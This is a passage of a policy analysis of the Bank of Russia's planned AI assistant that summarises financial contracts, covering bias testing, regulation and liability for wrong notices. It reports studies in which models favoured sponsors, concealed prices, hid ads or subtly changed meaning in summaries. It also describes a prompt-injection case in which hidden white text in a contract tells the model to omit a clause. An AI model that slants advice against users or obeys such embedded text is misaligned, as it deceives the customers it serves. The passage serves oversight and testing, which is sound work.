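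*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Addison Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave when a company's interests conflict with a user's. Most of the models sometimes put the company first, for example by recommending a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. Some concealed prices when a comparison was unfavourable.

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2025), Brian Tang and colleagues had 179 people use a chatbot, which inserted advertisements into its answers for some of them. Participants struggled to detect the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones.

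An assistant that explains one contract has less room for favouritism than one that ranks banks or suggests products, but it still has to choose which terms to mention, in what order and with what emphasis. "The rate falls to 12% after two months" and "You get a higher rate for the first two months" can describe the same deposit. Kran and colleagues also tested whether models change the meaning of a text when they rephrase or summarise it, which they call "sneaking". Other language models, acting as judges, found it in 79% of those tests. The tested models are now old and the prompts were written to provoke the behaviour, so the figure is not an estimate for the summary notices, but it does show that summaries should be tested for bias.

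The studies of sponsorship also suggest that the regulator needs to verify everything the model receives. A model in a bank's app usually receives hidden general instructions along with the visible request. If a bank could add "be positive about our products" to those instructions, the notice could be slanted even though the verified prompt was unchanged.

Anyone with access to the system could test fairly cheaply whether it favours an owner. The tester could take 50 contracts and produce a notice for each under six bank names, including Sberbank and Yandex's bank, changing nothing else. The tester should repeat each of these 300 runs several times. If the notices with Sberbank's name mention fewer drawbacks, that would suggest favouritism. The software could also remove the bank's name before the model reads the contract, although a model might still recognise a well-known product from its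 terms.

There seems to be no public sign that GigaChat or the Yandex models favour their owners in this task, or that anyone has checked.

### An assistant that works for the customer

Mamuta has also talked about a different kind of assistant, a personal AI helper that chooses a bank for its user. At the Bank of Russia's Financial Congress in July 2026, he said that people choosing a bank now look first at the service they need, and that banks add an emotional element to keep them longer. ПРАЙМ quoted him as saying that if people start leaving that choice to their own AI helpers, the central bank will watch for manipulation, and people must be sure that the helpers "work in their interests".

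Nobody would call the assistant planned for 2027 a helper on the customer's side in that sense. The customer doesn't choose it, can't change its instructions and meets it only in the seller's own channels, whether an app, a website or an offline one. It also has some real advantages over a helper of the customer's own:

| | Assistant in the bank's own channels | Assistant the customer picks |
|---|---|---|
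| Who sees the notice | Every customer the bank shows it to | People who think of asking |
| Documents | The bank can supply them automatically | The customer has to find and upload them |
| Instructions | The same approved prompt for everyone | Whatever the customer asks |
| Comparison with other banks | None announced | Possible, if the assistant has current offers |
| Privacy | The bank already holds the contract | Another company may receive it |
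| Main conflict of interest | The seller controls the screen | The developer may have sponsors or a bank of its own |

A saver who distrusts Sberbank's app and opens GigaChat instead is still using a product of Sberbank's group. A general chatbot from a company with no bank may still earn money from advertising. Customers who choose their own assistant can also leave it, which is useful, but most people have no way of telling whether its advice is slanted.

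The two kinds could work together. Banks could let customers download the full set of documents in one file, and the Bank of Russia could publish the verified prompts. Customers could then run the same prompt on the same contract with another model and compare the answers, or have a relative, a journalist or a consumer organisation do it for them.

Publishing the prompt would make it easier for firms to draft contracts that get around it. But the banks that run the assistant may see the prompt anyway, and secrecy would then mainly keep it from customers and researchers. It might be better to publish the prompt and keep the regulator's test contracts secret.

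### Voluntary or compulsory?

Regulation could follow the voluntary period, Парламентская газета reported. Mamuta himself said only that the Bank of Russia would "somehow" make the arrangement permanent.

The best argument for requiring banks to take part is that those with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. Although the July deposit memorandum had few signatories, according to RB.RU, it shows that a short list of large banks can cover much of the market. But a saver who moves to an unfamiliar bank for an unusually high rate is more likely to choose one that isn't on the list. A requirement would also make notices comparable across the whole market.

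Supporters of voluntary use can point out that nobody has published an error rate for the assistant. If it misses a certain kind of clause, it is much better to discover this at ten banks than at three hundred. A compulsory prompt would also be slower to correct if each change had to go through a formal procedure. Many banks have no AI of their own, so a rule that took effect quickly would push them to use whichever AI was ready, quite possibly a competitor's.

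The argument for starting with voluntary use looks stronger for now, provided that the Bank of Russia uses the six months to measure errors. It gets weaker with time because, if the notices prove accurate, customers of the banks that stayed out will be missing something useful for no good reason.

The Bank of Russia could require every firm to give customers a short, correct notice with certain contents before they sign, but let firms choose whether to use AI to produce it. A small bank with three standard deposits could have a lawyer write the notices in an afternoon, while a large insurer could use the common assistant. This would fit the regulator's approach to AI, which it calls "technologically neutral".

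### The Bank of Russia's wider AI policy

The assistant is unusual for the Bank of Russia, which otherwise prefers to give advice about AI. In July 2025 it sent financial firms an information letter with a code of ethics, *Кодекс этики в сфере разработки и применения искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025). Every measure in the code is a recommendation, and several would apply to the summary notices.

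Under the code, when a firm uses AI and this isn't obvious, it should tell customers and give them full and accurate information about the risks. It should also label material created by a large generative model. The code exempts editing that doesn't substantially change the content, but a summary that shrinks 40 pages to one probably goes beyond editing. It also exempts cases with no risk of harm to customers, but a wrong notice can harm them. A bank should therefore label the notice as written by AI.

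The code also recommends offering customers the option of dealing with an employee instead of the AI, and having an employee review a decision made with AI if the customer asks. It is unclear whether a notice counts as a "decision", so the second recommendation may not cover a customer who thinks their notice is wrong. The Bank of Russia could fix this with one sentence in its letter.

Firms should set quality indicators for their AI and check it against them both during development and in use. Each firm sets its own indicators, which is reasonable for a bank's private chatbot. With a common assistant, however, one bank could tolerate an error in one notice out of 50 and another in one out of 1,000.

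When firms assess the risk of an AI system, they should consider how many customers it serves, whether it is used in services to customers and whether a third party developed it. The assistant could raise all three concerns. For systems that a firm rates as high-risk, the code recommends that employees oversee the AI's decisions. It also recommends a way for customers to complain and a database of incidents. If the Bank of Russia does not supervise an outside supplier, the financial firm should make sure the supplier follows the code. A technology company could therefore write notices for millions of bank customers while the regulator can influence it only through the banks.

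The November 2025 consultation paper mostly explains how the regulator intends to proceed. The regulator favours a risk-based approach and promises to monitor whether firms follow the code, collect good examples and write further guidance. One in five financial organisations already used AI, and another third planned to introduce it within three years, according to the Bank of Russia (2025). After the discussion, the regulator again chose "soft regulation". The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) says that the market already follows the code, but gives no figures. It also says that a collection of best practices was planned for 2026. The pilot's test results would be a useful addition to that collection.

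In June 2026 the Bank of Russia added recommendations on information security. Its *AI security in finance* (2026) describes them as the Bank's first document to set out the risks of adopting AI systematically. The full *Методические рекомендации* (2026) again list hallucinations among those risks.

The recommendations warn that someone can use specially prepared input to change or bypass a model's instructions. A contract the assistant reads is also input, so a firm could, at least in theory, hide a line in white type that tells the model to leave out clause 14. The customer would not see the line, and the verified prompt would be unchanged. The recommendations also list the secret replacement of a model as a threat and recommend certified tools to check that suppliers' models have not been altered. If all the notices are supposed to come from the same system, the regulator could use such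 checks to confirm that they do.

The recommendation on human checks applies only to automatic operations in critical processes, such as payments, when the firm has rated the security risk as high. A bank could reasonably decide that a summary notice is not such a process. The recommended contract terms with suppliers make them liable only for breaches of information security. A notice that leaves out a fee because the model misread the contract is not usually a security breach.

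Of the four documents, only the draft market strategy for 2027–2029 directly provides for extending the pilot. ПРАЙМ reported that the draft also mentions AI that would check whether a product matches its stated characteristics and help a customer write a claim. The Bank of Russia thinks such tools could make consumer protection more accessible and speed up the handling of complaints.

The code recommends complaint channels and the security document covers suppliers' breaches, but neither specifies who pays when the notice is wrong, so a customer who has lost money has to rely on general law.

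### A fee that the notice leaves out

The contract for the second credit card in the earlier example includes a cash withdrawal fee that the summary notice does not mention. A customer reads the notice, signs, withdraws 50,000 roubles and finds that the bank has charged 2,340.

The contract very probably prevails. Under Article 431 of the Civil Code, a court interpreting a contract starts with the literal meaning of its words. It looks at negotiations and the parties' behaviour only if the text, read as a whole, leaves the meaning unclear. A clause that sets a fee of 3.9% plus 390 roubles is quite clear. The notice would help the customer more if the clause were ambiguous. In 2018 the Supreme Court told lower courts to resolve remaining doubts against the party that drafted the wording, and to presume that the drafter was the professional party, such as the bank in a loan agreement.

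Russia's consumer credit law already ranks the documents for a loan or credit card. If the lender's general terms contradict the individual terms, the individual terms apply. The ranking does not include AI-written summaries.

Even if the fee is valid, the customer can still have a claim over the failure to inform them. Article 10 of the Law on Protection of Consumer Rights requires sellers to give consumers, in good time, the accurate information they need to choose properly. Under Article 12, a consumer who did not get it can withdraw from the contract within a reasonable time, recover what they paid and claim compensation for losses. The court must assume the consumer has no specialist knowledge. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2012 that the law's general rules on information also apply to financial services.

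The firm can escape liability by proving force majeure or another ground that the law provides. A mistake in a supplier's software is not obviously either. Under Article 403 of the Civil Code, a debtor also answers for third parties to whom it has entrusted its obligations. A bank that blames the model for a mistake therefore has a weak defence, at least if the notice counts as information from the bank.

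The first unsettled point is whether the bank is responsible when the notice omits a fee that appears in the contract. The bank would argue that it gave the customer the full contract, including the fee, and that the notice was an extra. The customer would reply that the bank displayed a document called "What to pay attention to", which people naturally expect to include such things. Both arguments are reasonable, and no published Russian court decision appears to deal with an AI-written summary of a financial contract.

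The customer has a stronger case if the notice says "no fee for cash withdrawals" than if it doesn't mention cash. The case is also stronger if the bank presented the notice as complete. A customer's lawyer would quote the FinTech Association's assurance, reported by CNews, that readers need not fear missing important terms. A line reading "AI wrote this summary; the contract prevails" would probably protect the bank only in part, because consumer law voids terms that unlawfully limit a consumer's rights, and a bank cannot use a disclaimer to remove its duty to inform.

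The loss from an omission depends on what the customer would otherwise have done. If they needed the cash urgently and would have paid the fee anyway, they may have lost nothing. If they had a free debit card with them, they lost 2,340 roubles. With a car insurance policy, the loss could be the price of a car, and the owner would have to show that another insurer would have covered the theft.

| Whom the customer could claim against | What the law already offers | What is unsettled |
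|---|---|---|
| The bank or insurer | The duty to inform, and compensation for losses | Whether handing over the full contract is enough when the notice was wrong |
| The model's supplier | General rules on compensation for harm | Whether a supplier with no contract with the customer owes anything for a lost sum of money |
| The Bank of Russia | Article 1069 of the Civil Code, on harm from unlawful official acts | How the article applies to approving a prompt, and whether a poor prompt could be "unlawful" |

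In practice most customers would claim compensation from the bank. They know its name, have a contract with it and may never learn which model wrote the notice. The bank could then try to recover what it paid from the supplier, if their agreement allows it. This could be awkward if the supplier belongs to Sberbank's group and the bank competes with Sberbank.

A claim against the Bank of Russia looks the hardest to win. The customer would have to show that the regulator acted unlawfully, and approving a prompt that omits a question about cash withdrawals may be careless without being unlawful. While use is voluntary, the regulator can also argue that the bank chose to show the notice. That argument gets weaker if the assistant becomes compulsory, because a bank could then fairly object to paying for mistakes in a text it must display but cannot edit, produced from instructions it did not write.

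The regulator would have a conflict of interest even if no court ever made it pay, because it would handle complaints about notices that came from its own prompts. Customers can take most claims of up to 500,000 roubles against banks and insurers to Russia's financial ombudsman free of charge. But the Bank of Russia's board appoints the chief ombudsman, so a customer who wants a decision from someone with no connection to the regulator may have to go to court.

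### Ways to settle it in advance

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to pay Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages after he relied on incorrect information from its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled this out. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that the web page was more reliable than the chatbot.

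The decision has no force in Russia, and it concerned a false statement, which is easier to prove than an omission. Still, it suggests that links from the notice to the contract may not fully protect a bank.

European Union law addresses a similar problem. Sellers must give small investors a short key information document for many packaged investments. Under Article 11 of the 2014 regulation, the firm that created the product is liable on the basis of that document alone only if it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the binding contract documents. An investor who relied on such a flawed document and lost money can claim damages under national law. The contract remains binding, and the firm has a strong reason to check the summary. Russia could adopt a similar rule for summary notices, but the rule would need to state whether an omission would make the firm liable.

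The assistant may start in January, before a law is passed. Until one is, the Bank of Russia could use its letter to recommend that participating banks promise to refund any fee their notice left out. This need not be expensive. If a bank issued a million notices, 1% of them omitted the cash withdrawal fee and each affected customer paid it once, the refunds would come to 23.4 million roubles, or about 23 roubles per notice. Insurers would want a limit, since one missed exclusion can cost millions, but a bank that refused to refund even small fees would show its customers that it has little confidence in the notice.
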